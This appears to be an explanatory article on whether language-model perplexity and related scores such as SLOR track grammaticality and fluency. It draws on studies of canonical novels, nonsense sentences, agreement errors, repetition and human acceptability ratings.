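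The sentence about the water also shows that surprisal can miss the word a reader would find strange. "Arrested" had a surprisal of 6.88 under GPT-2, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,000. The only preceding word was "The", and "The arrested" could easily continue with "man". Momen and colleagues then gave GPT-2 the whole sentence with a blank in place of "arrested", followed by the full sentence, and measured the word's surprisal in the full sentence. It rose to 13.76, a probability of about one in a million.

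An ordinary perplexity calculation never looks ahead like this. It presumably assigns much of the surprise to "water" instead, since police don't arrest water. Someone using the token scores to find a badly chosen word might pick "water", even though it is the most ordinary noun in the sentence.

Momen and colleagues also measured GPT-2's perplexity on the four kinds of text. It was 73 for academic writing, 89 for news, 108 for fiction and 134 for conversation. These values are high because the researchers scored each sentence without the ones before it. Transcribed conversation contains fragments and false starts, which may help to explain its score. Published fiction is usually edited, but its perplexity was still almost 50% higher than academic writing's.

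### Literary novels

Literary critics have long argued that good writing should be hard to predict. In 1917, the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky proposed that art makes familiar things strange so that we notice them again, which he called defamiliarization. If he was right, a writer may choose a wording because it is improbable. Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024) drew on this idea in *Perplexing Canon* to predict that canonical novels would have higher perplexity than others.

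They tested this on 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, which the corpus's compilers had chosen largely by how many libraries held them. They counted 745 as canonical because the author appeared in the Norton Anthology or often on college reading lists, or because the book was a Penguin Classic or a contender for a major literary prize. The other 8,344 included many successful and respected books.

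GPT-2's training data may have included some of these novels, which would make them easier to predict. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another model of the same design from scratch, using only news stories. The table shows the average perplexities.

| Scoring model | Canonical novels | Other novels |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on news | 81.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 34.2 | 28.0 |
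| GPT-2, largest version | 21.8 | 17.7 |

The canonical novels' perplexity was between 22% and 25% higher than that of the other novels under all three models. If low perplexity were a sign of fluency, canonical novelists would be less fluent, on average, than other novelists. Memorised text cannot explain the gap under the news-trained model, and it might have narrowed the gap under GPT-2, because famous novels are the most likely to appear in training data.

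The gap is modest compared with the variation among books. Under the smallest GPT-2, it is 6.2 points, while the standard deviation is 9.4 among the other novels and 15.2 among the canonical ones. Many canonical novels must therefore be more predictable than a typical non-canonical one. The gap barely changed when Wu and colleagues kept only one book per author, so it is not due to a few prolific writers.

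*The Graduate* by Charles Webb had the lowest perplexity of all, 8.9 under the smallest GPT-2, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* had the highest, 306. Webb's hero "graduated from a small eastern college on a day in June", which is plain narrative in common words. Joyce begins with "riverrun, past Eve and Adam's, from swerve of shore to bend of bay", and he made up the word "riverrun".

Joyce breaks the rules of spelling and grammar throughout *Finnegans Wake*, so it is not a good example of standard English with high perplexity. Some of the other high scores have similar explanations. *Nights with Uncle Remus* by Joel Chandler Harris spells out dialect phonetically, as in "Ez ter dat" for "as to that". Jack Kerouac's *Doctor Sax* is full of invented words and sometimes leaves out the verb. All of this is intentional, but it can raise perplexity for some of the same reasons that spelling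 mistakes and missing words do.

The more general differences between the two groups involve no rule-breaking. Canonical novels had 1.62 nouns and adjectives for every verb, compared with 1.50 in the others, and this ratio was among the features most strongly correlated with perplexity. Canonical novels also had a more varied vocabulary and, on average, longer words and sentences. Wu and colleagues point out that nouns can be very specific and diverse, so each one carries more information and is harder to guess. These correlations do not establish how much each feature contributes to perplexity.

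Wu and colleagues did not account for when the books were published, and older English may be harder for a model trained on modern text. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues report in *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) that the number of prestigious or best-selling novels in the same corpus is fairly steady from decade to decade. Publication dates could still explain part of the gap if the remaining novels are spread differently across the decades.

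High perplexity is not a sign of good writing. Bizzoni and colleagues found that canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity, while bestsellers and books with high ratings on the review site GoodReads were below average. Under the news-trained model, bestsellers had an average perplexity of 64, compared with 68 for non-canonical novels, 73 for prize contenders and 85 for novels that qualified through the anthology, the reading lists or Penguin Classics. Critics and professors seem to favour less predictable novels and the wider public more predictable ones, but neither preference has much to do with whether the sentences are grammatical.

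### Grammatical sentences that make no sense

A model's probabilities may not distinguish an inventive phrase from a meaningless one. Momen and colleagues mention an earlier test in which Google's BERT gave new metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones but did not clearly separate them from nonsense. Nonsense can be grammatical, so it is useful for testing whether surprisal responds to grammar in particular.

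Leivada and colleagues' experiment, which the previous section introduced, is a test of this kind. Each of its 50 sets contains five versions of a sentence that differ only in the last two words. These are two of the sets:

| Version | John was craving a glass of ... | Last week we found out that Dan was gifted a ... |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | cold water | luxurious car |
| Rarer | cold beer | luxurious yacht |
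| Reversed | water cold | car luxurious |
| Odd | cold tears | luxurious denture |
| Senseless | cold laptops | luxurious toothache |

Only the reversed version is ungrammatical. For each of eight models, Leivada and colleagues calculated how much higher each altered sentence's total surprisal was than the ordinary sentence's. If surprisal were a good guide to grammar, the increase should have been smallest for the rarer version, larger for the odd one, larger still for the senseless one and largest for the reversed one.

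The rarer versions were not significantly more surprising than the ordinary ones under any model. The other three kinds were much more surprising than the rarer versions. Leivada and colleagues express these differences as Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to the spread of the data. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large, and d was above 1.8 for all three kinds under every model. The models were therefore clearly sensitive to the reversed word order.

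The models were even more sensitive to nonsense. When Leivada and colleagues compared the senseless versions with the reversed ones, d ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across the eight models, and the average difference in surprisal was between 2.3 and 4.7 units. If these units are bits, as the paper's definition of surprisal implies, the senseless change made a sentence roughly 5 to 27 times less probable than the reversal did.

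The odd versions were significantly more surprising than the reversed ones under a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (d = 0.44). There was no significant difference under the other seven models, but the two effects may still differ, because estimates from 50 sets are imprecise. Under the Mistral model, for example, the odd versions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 units less surprising than the reversed ones to 2.3 units more surprising.

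These are all averages, and individual sentences overlapped heavily. Leivada and colleagues found no clear cutoff above which a sentence was ungrammatical. They compare the problem to judging whether a dish has too much salt by watching the diner's face, since too much oregano also produces a grimace.

"Water" is one of the easiest words to predict after "a glass of", so the reversed version raises perplexity little, if at all, at that point. The next word, "cold", is unexpected but not yet wrong, because the sentence could continue "cold enough to hurt his teeth". The error becomes certain only when the sentence stops after "cold". "Laptops" is very unlikely after "a glass of cold", and no continuation would make it much more sensible. This may explain why the reversal raised perplexity less than the nonsense did, although the experiment did not measure the words separately.

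The result cannot be explained by further training as assistants, which can distort a model's probabilities. Some of the eight models had such training, but the two Gemma models, Mistral and Pythia did not, and in those models d for the senseless versions against the reversed ones was between 0.77 and 0.92. Word frequency does not seem to explain the result either, since differences in the frequency of the final nouns did not significantly predict differences in surprisal under any model.

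The experiment tested only one kind of grammatical error, however, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that others might behave differently. Putting the adjective after the noun is normal in Spanish and other languages in the models' training data, which may have made the reversed versions less surprising. A more serious problem is that there is no common scale for comparing the severity of grammatical errors and nonsense. Scrambling the whole sentence might have raised surprisal far more than "cold laptops" did, and a slightly wrong verb ending might have raised it less than "cold tears" did. The experiment therefore cannot show that models are generally more sensitive to meaning than to grammar.

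The senseless sentences also use different words from the reversed ones, so the comparison is less direct. Leivada and colleagues describe an experiment by Kauf and colleagues (2024) that avoids this problem by rearranging the same words. Models tended to give "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when the second event was merely unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". All four sentences are grammatical and each pair uses the same words, so the difference in probability must come from who is doing what to whom.

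## Faulty text with low perplexity: common errors and repetition

In Hu and colleagues' framework, a grammatical error makes a sentence less probable by some factor. A faulty text can still have low perplexity if that factor is small, as it is for mistakes people often make, or if the rest of the text is predictable enough to offset the error.

### Agreement errors

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical because the subject is "key", so the verb should be "is". As *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* notes, people often make this mistake when a plural noun, which linguists call an attractor, comes between a singular subject and its verb. Any large collection of human writing will contain many errors of this kind, so a model that predicts such writing well has to give them some probability.

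A model may also favour the wrong verb simply because that verb often follows the previous word. "Cabinets are" is much more common than "cabinets is", so even a model that used only the previous word would give "are" a higher probability. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023) compared people with a neural language model on agreement. When the attractor was close to the verb and agreed with it, the model tended to accept the faulty sentence, while people mostly did not. The paper suggests that short sequences of words play a key role in the behaviour of both.

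Word pairs are probably not the whole explanation. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined how well GPT-2 Medium matches verbs to their subjects. The model did worse when a noun came between the subject and the verb, even when that noun matched the subject in number and so should have made the correct verb easier to predict. It also always did worse with singular subjects, such as "key", than with plural ones.

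Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox, in *The Science of Language in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), compare the sentence about the key with a correct one that begins with the same five words and continues "was so thoroughly rusted that it was impossible to fit into the keyhole". Under GPT-2, one is 146 trillion times as probable as the other. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* quotes this ratio as favouring the long, correct sentence, but it almost certainly favours the short, faulty one.

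The paper cites the pair to show that models do not always give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities, so the ratio as quoted contradicts the paper's argument. The ratio is also hard to believe. The two sentences share their first five words, so any difference in probability must come from their endings. For the long sentence to be 146 trillion times as probable, GPT-2 would have to give "are on the table" a probability of at most one in 146 trillion, even if it predicted all 13 words of the other ending with certainty.

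Even in the right direction, the ratio does not show that the faulty sentence has lower perplexity, because perplexity is averaged per word, and the correct sentence has 18 words while the faulty one has nine. A factor of 146 trillion is a difference of 32.6 nats in total surprisal. If the faulty sentence has a total surprisal of S, the averages per word are S/9 for the faulty sentence and (S + 32.6)/18 for the correct one. The correct sentence therefore has the lower perplexity whenever S is above 32.6, which means a perplexity above about 37 for the faulty sentence. A perplexity that high would not be unusual for a sentence without context, judging by GPT-2's scores in the metaphor study described earlier.

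In an example from Futrell's lecture, GPT-2 gave "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Both sentences have seven words, so the error raises perplexity per word by only about 18%. Replacing "rusty" with a less common word such as "corroded" could easily have a larger effect.

The factor of 3.25 reflects more than the error, because the two sentences differ in the noun rather than the verb. One is about several keys and the other probably about one. "The key to the" may well be a more common opening than "The keys to the", since people write about the key to success or the key to a problem. If so, the faulty sentence gains some probability from its opening, which offsets part of what it loses from the wrong verb.

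### Common words and narrow vocabulary

People don't often make mistakes like "Snails died the old", an example from the same lecture, but GPT-2 gave it a higher probability than the correct sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired". The faulty string has a perplexity of about 4,900 and the correct sentence about 13,800, calculated by raising 2 to the power of each string's surprisal per word. Both perplexities are very high, but the faulty string's is about a third of the correct sentence's.

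The likely reason is vocabulary. "Crustaceans" and "expired" are much rarer than the everyday words "died" and "old", and they seem to reduce the probability more than the error does. The error also isn't definite until the string ends, because "Snails died the old" could continue with "-fashioned way".

The order could change if we calculated perplexity per token, as programs normally do. GPT-2 often splits rare words into several tokens, and the later tokens are usually easy to predict from the first. For example, if it split the faulty string into five tokens and the correct sentence into six, their perplexities would be about 890 and 570. The correct sentence would then score better, but only because "crustaceans" is a long word.

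This is less of a problem for the earlier moon example. "The moon emerge" and "The moons emerge" both have three words, so the faulty one, which has lower surprisal, also has lower perplexity per word.

A rare name can have the same effect as a rare noun. Hu and colleagues compare the correct sentence "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the faulty "He went to the store herself". Far more sentences begin with "He" than with "Cordelia", so a model might reasonably give the faulty sentence a higher probability.

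Text by a writer with a small vocabulary may have low perplexity throughout. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven programs that try to detect machine-written text. Low perplexity is a common clue in this task. On average, the programs misclassified about 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as machine-written. They rarely made this mistake with 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven programs misclassified had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

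Liang and colleagues think the programs misclassified the TOEFL essays because people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence structures, which makes their text easier to predict. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in those essays more like a native speaker's, and the programs' average error rate fell to about 12%. When they simplified the word choices in the American essays, the programs misclassified more of them.

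The programs' classifications are only indirect evidence about perplexity, and the study did not compare correct essays with faulty ones. But learners' essays usually contain some grammatical mistakes, each of which would normally raise perplexity. The low scores suggest that predictable vocabulary can lower perplexity more than the mistakes raise it. A teacher who marked essays by perplexity might reward students more for avoiding unfamiliar words than for correcting their grammar.

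### Repetition

Repetition can lower perplexity far more than simple vocabulary does. Text generators sometimes repeat the same words over and over. Wang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose answer ends in "computer science science science". To imitate this fault, they took 2,786 texts, averaging 87 tokens, from well-regarded Wikipedia articles, repeated the last few tokens of each, and measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large.

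| Tokens repeated | Number of repeats | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 88 | 25% |
| Last 1 | 12 | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| Last 5 | 12 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating the last ten tokens twelve times reduced the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8 and did not raise the perplexity of any text. Anyone who took low perplexity as a sign of fluency would conclude that the repetition had greatly improved the writing.

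The averages are somewhat misleading. The standard deviation of the original scores was 3,546, more than eight times their average of 412, so a few texts with very high perplexities must account for much of that average. When Wang and colleagues repeated only the last token once, the average fell to 235, which they present as evidence that even one repeated token lowers perplexity. But perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, as it should when an error is added. The percentages in the last column are more informative. They show that perplexity can often detect a single repeated token but almost never a repeated phrase of ten tokens.

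When we add a token to the end of a text, the perplexity falls if the token's surprisal is below the text's average. This happens whenever the model gives the token a probability greater than one divided by the current perplexity. For a text with a perplexity of 40, any token with a probability above one in 40 will lower the score, even if the token is incorrect or useless.

Repeated tokens are easy to predict because models can copy from earlier text. GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, neural networks that can use all the earlier tokens in their context to predict the next one. During training, transformers develop components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. This improves predictions for ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur. If an article has already mentioned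 the Circus Maximus, for example, "Maximus" is a good guess the next time "Circus" appears.

The model often assigns low probability to the start of the first copy, because nothing earlier indicates that the text will repeat. After a few matching tokens, it can predict the rest of the copy from the original. Later copies are even easier to predict, because the text has already repeated.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Repeating a single token, which leaves no easily predicted continuation to offset the initial surprise, raised perplexity in most texts. Repeating five tokens once raised it in 39% of texts, and repeating ten raised it in only 2.4%, presumably because the longer copies contained more easily predicted tokens.

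We can also estimate how far perplexity could fall. If the model predicted every repeated token with certainty, the total surprisal would stay the same, but the average would now be over a longer text. Adding R repeated tokens to a text of N tokens with perplexity P would give:

new perplexity = P^(N/(N + R))

Twelve repeats of ten tokens add 120 tokens. The perplexity of an 87-token text would then fall from 40 to 4.7, and that of a ten-token text from 400 to 1.6. Perplexity therefore falls most for short texts that start with very high values, which helps explain why the average dropped so steeply. The standard deviation also fell, from 3,546 to 3.2.

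Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repetition makes a text longer and that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway. However, length alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because copies add very little surprisal compared with new sentences. They also found that repeating a whole text two, three or four times lowered perplexity.

People repeat words for emphasis, and songs have refrains, but perplexity does not distinguish these uses from a malfunction. Generators that always choose highly probable tokens are especially prone to getting stuck in repetition, and the resulting text can have low perplexity because its tokens are so probable.

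The experiment used only one model, from 2019. Later transformers can also copy earlier text, often from much further back, so they may well assign low perplexity to repeated text too, although the size of the effect could differ.

### Impossible events described in related words

A sentence can also have low perplexity because its words belong to the same topic, even if it describes something impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with the same sentence ending in "explorer". Both sentences are grammatical. An explorer could conceivably give someone a parking ticket and a brake could not, but brakes have more to do with cars.

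The researchers wanted to separate three properties that usually go together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical and whether the words are related. Their English sentences came in sets of five that differed in one word, as in this example:

| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
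| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Each comparison used 154 pairs of sentences in English or 57 in Mandarin, and measured how often a model gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The measure was whole-sentence probability rather than perplexity. Since the two sentences in a pair differ by only one word, perplexity would rank them in the same order unless the two differing words split into different numbers of tokens.

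The first experiment tested whether 35 models could distinguish typical events from impossible ones. They generally could, but they did worse when the impossible word was related to the context. For example, they were more likely to rank the related word "medication" above "doctor" than to rank the unrelated word "stamp" above it.

The second experiment used possible but unusual events and only models whose training included Mandarin. When the possible word was unrelated to the context and the impossible word was related, as with "guest" and "medication", every model performed at or below chance, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. On average, the models were below chance in both languages. One Mandarin pair translates as "The student hung the math problem", which is odd but possible, and "The student baffled the math problem", which is impossible.

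Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models partly rely on relatedness as a shortcut, which usually works because most texts stay on the same topic from one sentence to the next. People seem to use this shortcut too. They describe an earlier study in which people read about a visit to an art museum that involved "waiting in a long ...". The expected word is "line", and both "painting" and "toothbrush" are impossible, but readers anticipated "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush". A later study found the same preference in language models.

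In a statistical analysis of the English pairs, the models were also more likely to choose wrongly when the impossible word was common or the possible word was rare. Relatedness and typicality still had clear effects after the analysis accounted for word frequency, so frequency alone does not explain the results.

The hardest comparison deliberately uses impossible sentences whose words are more closely related to the context than those in the possible sentences, so it does not show that models usually prefer impossible sentences. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave impossible sentences lower probabilities overall than merely implausible ones. They also cite a study of sentences about someone who fills an old sweater to use as a pillow. Filling it with leaves is unusual but possible, while filling it with water would not work. In this study, the possible and impossible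 words were about equally related to the context. GPT-3 gave the possible versions higher probabilities on average, but the older models BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently.

Some of the impossible sentences might have a plausible reading. For example, "by the brake" could be the start of "by the brake inspector". Michaelov and colleagues tried to rule this out by ending each sentence with a full stop. People in an earlier study had also rated the impossible English sentences as significantly less plausible than the possible ones.

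Larger models did not reliably do better. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Performance generally improved with training on the other English comparisons but never rose above chance on the one like "guest" against "medication". If anything, the larger models got worse at it with more training. Some other families showed the same pattern. For instance, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of mGPT did better than the 13-billion-parameter version. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

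## Sentence length and word frequency, and scores that correct for them

A sentence's probability depends on how long it is and how common its words are, and neither has much to do with whether people find it acceptable. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, had English speakers rate the naturalness of 2,500 sentences of 8 to 25 words, and the correlation between rating and length was only about −0.1. Length and word frequency are also easy to measure, unlike the probability that someone wants to express a given message, so researchers have tried to correct for them. In most tests the corrected scores agree with human ratings better than perplexity does, though they leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

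### Why length matters

Longer texts tend to have lower total log probabilities, whatever their quality. Lau and colleagues point out that joining two acceptable sentences with a conjunction often gives another acceptable sentence, but its probability may be barely higher than the product of the two original sentences' probabilities.

Perplexity avoids this problem by averaging over tokens, but it tends to penalise short texts instead. The first few tokens of a text usually have high surprisal because the model has little or no context and must spread its probability over many possible tokens. They raise the average more in a short text, which has fewer of the later, more predictable tokens to offset them.

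To see both effects at once, suppose that the lack of context at the start adds 10 units of surprisal to any text, and that each token otherwise has a surprisal of 3. A text of n tokens then has a total surprisal of 10 + 3n and a perplexity of exp(3 + 10/n).

| Tokens | Total log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −25 | 148 |
| 10 | −40 | 55 |
| 25 | −85 | 30 |
| 100 | −310 | 22 |

These imaginary texts differ only in length. Total log probability ranks the shortest one best, and perplexity ranks it worst.

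Besides the repetition experiment described in the previous section, Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Large's perplexity varied with length in their 2,786 Wikipedia texts, which ranged from 3 to 481 tokens. Perplexity varied widely among texts shorter than 25 tokens, mostly between 100 and 1,000. It fell as length increased and was relatively stable above 100 tokens.

Short and long texts may differ in other ways, however. Some of the shortest texts were probably section headings, which this collection stores on lines of their own, and a heading may be hard to predict for reasons besides its length. Wang and colleagues' examples of splitting a text in two are more convincing, because the words stay the same:

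| Text | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Over the course of his reign, Nero often made rulings ..." (which the lower class liked) | 17 | 77.3 |
| "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity." | 10 | 187.9 |
| Both sentences together | 27 | 60.6 |

The joined text has a lower perplexity than either of its parts. If joining had only averaged their surprisals, its perplexity would have been about 107. The first sentence has the same context in both cases, so the improvement must come from the second. Calculated from the totals, the second sentence's perplexity was only about 40 when it followed the first. The word "Nero" is easier to predict after a sentence about Nero than at the start of a text.

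Scoring an essay one sentence at a time will therefore usually give higher perplexities than scoring it as a whole. A chatbot that gives brief answers may also look less fluent than one that gives long ones, even if its sentences are just as good.

### The effect of a full stop

A single punctuation mark can noticeably change the perplexity of a short text. Wang and colleagues deleted the final punctuation mark from each text in a slightly different selection from the same collection, and the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. When they deleted all the punctuation, it rose to 690.

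A full stop is usually easy to predict at the end of a finished sentence, so it lowers the average surprisal. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 50 and the model gives its full stop a probability of one half. The other nine tokens then have a perplexity of about 71. In a 100-token text with the same perplexity, deleting the final full stop would raise the perplexity only to about 52.

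The texts in this experiment averaged 102 tokens, so deleting one mark should have raised the perplexity of a typical text by only a few per cent. The much larger rise in the average must have come mainly from short texts, especially those whose perplexity was already very high. The standard deviation was 1,009 before the deletion and 2,196 after, so a few extreme texts could have strongly influenced both averages.

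Leaving out a full stop is a mistake, so some increase in perplexity is reasonable. But few readers would find a short sentence much less fluent without one. If one text generator ends its sentences with full stops and another doesn't, their perplexities could differ more than the quality of their prose does.

### Correcting for word frequency

Lau and colleagues note that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but "yak" is a much rarer word, so the second sentence is much less probable. To correct for this, we can compare each sentence's probability with what it would be if only the overall frequency of its words mattered.

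The unigram probability of a token is its share of all the tokens in a large collection of text. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the unigram log probability of the sentence, which ignores the order of the words and how well they fit together. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts this from the log probability under the language model and divides the result by the number of tokens:

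SLOR = (log probability − unigram log probability) ÷ length

Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed SLOR in 2012 for a different task, and Lau and colleagues applied it to acceptability. A higher score is supposed to mean a more acceptable sentence.

Suppose that each of the two sentences has five tokens, counting the full stop, and that "yak" is about 1,100 times rarer than "cat". The natural logarithm of 1,100 is about 7. If the model also considers "yak" about 1,100 times less likely than "cat" after "I saw a", the scores might look like this:

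| Score | "I saw a cat." | "I saw a yak." |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −20 | −27 |
| Unigram log probability | −30 | −37 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 221 |
| Difference between the log probabilities | 10 | 10 |
| SLOR | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The sentence about the yak has four times the perplexity of the other, but both have the same SLOR. A SLOR of 2.0 means that, on average, the context raised each token's probability to e², or about 7.4, times its overall frequency.

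The difference has to be divided by length because it tends to grow with every token. At 2 units per token, a 10-token sentence would have a difference of 20 and a 25-token sentence a difference of 50, so without the division the longer one would score higher even if it were no better.

The correction works perfectly in this example only because the model's probability for "yak" falls exactly in proportion to the word's frequency, which often doesn't happen. "Faso" is a rare word, but a good model will give it a probability close to 1 after "Burkina". If "Faso" made up one in ten million tokens, it would add about 16 to the difference. "The" makes up roughly one in 20 words of English, so it can add at most about 3. SLOR can therefore give a sentence a high score just because it contains a rare word that is predictable in context. It should also give a text a higher score for repeating a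 rare word, because the earlier use makes the repeat easier to predict.

### Ratings of machine-translated sentences

To test scores like these, Lau and colleagues needed sentences with a wide range of acceptability. They took sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing and speech, and used Google Translate to turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. One original sentence ended "their firepower was deadly" and had an average rating of 3.69 out of 4. The version translated through Spanish ended "their firepower was mortal" and was rated 3.00. The version translated through Japanese ended "firepower they were fatal" and was rated 1.18.

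They did the same with Wikipedia sentences in English, German, Spanish and Russian. They trained several language models on about 100 million words each and measured how closely various scores matched the average ratings. The table shows the correlations for a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The last column shows how well one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. Lau and colleagues estimated this correlation in two ways.

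| Sentences | Log probability | Mean log probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67–0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74–0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66–0.71 |

Mean log probability, which ranks sentences in the same order as perplexity, had a correlation 0.06 to 0.16 lower than SLOR's in all five collections. Subtracting the unigram log probability without dividing by length gave a correlation of 0.31 for the British National Corpus and 0.33 for English Wikipedia, so in these tests the frequency correction was useful only when combined with the length correction.

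The square of a score's correlation with the ratings gives the share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for. SLOR's correlation for the British National Corpus is 0.53, so it accounts for about 28% of the variation, nearly twice the 15% for mean log probability. Most of the variation is still unexplained.

The test may also be easier than judging ordinary writing. A bad translation often contains several errors, and perplexity detects jumbled text better than it detects a single small mistake. The good and bad versions of each sentence also had roughly the same intended meaning, so although meanings varied between originals, the bad sentences as a group did not have more probable meanings than the good ones.

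SLOR did much worse on 133 example sentences from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Experts had removed the examples with odd meanings, so the rest differed mainly in grammar. The network's SLOR correlated with people's ratings at 0.23 or 0.25, depending on the training text. The network's uncorrected log probability did better, at 0.32 or 0.35.

Lau and colleagues also tried scores based on the few words in a sentence with the lowest probabilities relative to their frequency. When they scored each textbook sentence by its single worst word, a simple model that used only the previous word reached a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings. They suggest this worked because the sentences were short and often had an error at one particular word. Averaging over the whole sentence would dilute such an error. But the same score reached a correlation of only 0.04 when it was computed from the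 network's probabilities, so it is not a dependable alternative.

### The dispute over linguists' examples

Lau and colleagues concluded that human knowledge of grammar could be probabilistic, rather than a set of rules that divides sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) objected that garbled translations were the wrong test of this claim. They argued that because linguists develop their theories using carefully chosen examples, the models should handle those too.

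They tested the recurrent network and a simpler model that used the previous two words on three sets of sentences. The first came from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, the second came from Adger's textbook, and the third consisted of all 120 orders of the words in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". SLOR's correlation with people's ratings was 0.36 to 0.39 for the journal sentences, 0.52 to 0.55 for the textbook sentences, and 0.32 to 0.44 for the reordered ones.

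Sprouse and colleagues also compared SLOR with linguists' markings of the sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. These markings correlated with ordinary people's ratings at 0.78 for the journal sentences and 0.87 for the textbook sentences. When they turned SLOR into a yes-or-no judgment, using whichever cutoff worked best, it correlated with the ratings at only 0.38 to 0.43 for the journal sentences and 0.51 to 0.54 for the textbook sentences.

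Lastly, they compared the average SLOR of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each contrast that linguists had drawn. The ungrammatical sentences had the higher average in 23% to 24% of the contrasts from the journal and 12% to 15% of those from the textbook.

Lappin and Lau argue in their reply, *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, that the comparison with linguists' markings is circular. The markings are human judgments, so their correlation with other human judgments shows how well people agree. It does not show how well a grammar would do, because no one has built one that can classify all these sentences automatically. Lappin and Lau suggest treating the linguists' correlation as an upper limit and dividing the network's correlation by it, which gives 0.58 for the textbook and, by their calculation, 0.56 for the journal. But they use 0.71 as the linguists'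 correlation for the journal, while Sprouse and colleagues report 0.78. With the correct figure, the result is 0.51.

Lappin and Lau are right that the experiment did not compare two models of grammar. This matters for the dispute about human knowledge, but less for using SLOR to measure grammaticality. Such a measure should agree with human judgments, and SLOR falls well short of that on linguists' examples. Lappin and Lau also point out that Sprouse and colleagues trained the models only on the British National Corpus, although training on Wikipedia had generally given better results.

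All 120 orderings of Chomsky's sentence have the same words and the same length, so they also have the same unigram log probability. Correcting for length and word frequency therefore can't change their ranking, and SLOR puts them in the same order as perplexity. The choice of model did make a large difference. The simpler model disagreed with people's preferences between Chomsky's sentence and its reorderings 35% of the time, and the network disagreed 12% of the time.

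In *Can Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio Predict Acceptability and Satiation?*, Lu, Merchan and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to calculate SLOR for sentences from several earlier rating studies. SLOR accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, similar to the 32% for the older recurrent network on English Wikipedia.

Lu and colleagues also studied satiation, the tendency of some odd sentences to seem more acceptable after people have read several like them. To imitate this, they trained GPT-2 further on small sets of such sentences, and SLOR rose. People's ratings of sentences like "Who does the king believe the claim that the prince envied?" improve more slowly than their ratings of the other two types in the experiment, but in GPT-2 the SLOR of these sentences rose faster than one of the other types and about as fast as the other. This remained true when the researchers reduced the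 repetition of particular words in the training sentences.

### Fluency ratings and learners' essays

People who evaluate text generators usually want to measure fluency, and Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, tested how well SLOR does this. They used 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten texts. People had rated each output's fluency from 1 to 3, and the lowest-rated included "Even $15 was The HSUS."

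Kann and colleagues trained a recurrent network on news articles and compared its scores with the ratings. They also tested ROUGE-L, a common measure of how much of a text matches an example written by a person.

| Score | Correlation with fluency ratings |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.325 |
| Mean log probability | 0.403 |
| ROUGE-L with one human example | 0.406 |
| ROUGE-L with several human examples | 0.429 |
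| SLOR | 0.454 |

SLOR did best, even though it needs no human examples. It accounts for about 21% of the variation in ratings, compared with 11% for perplexity.

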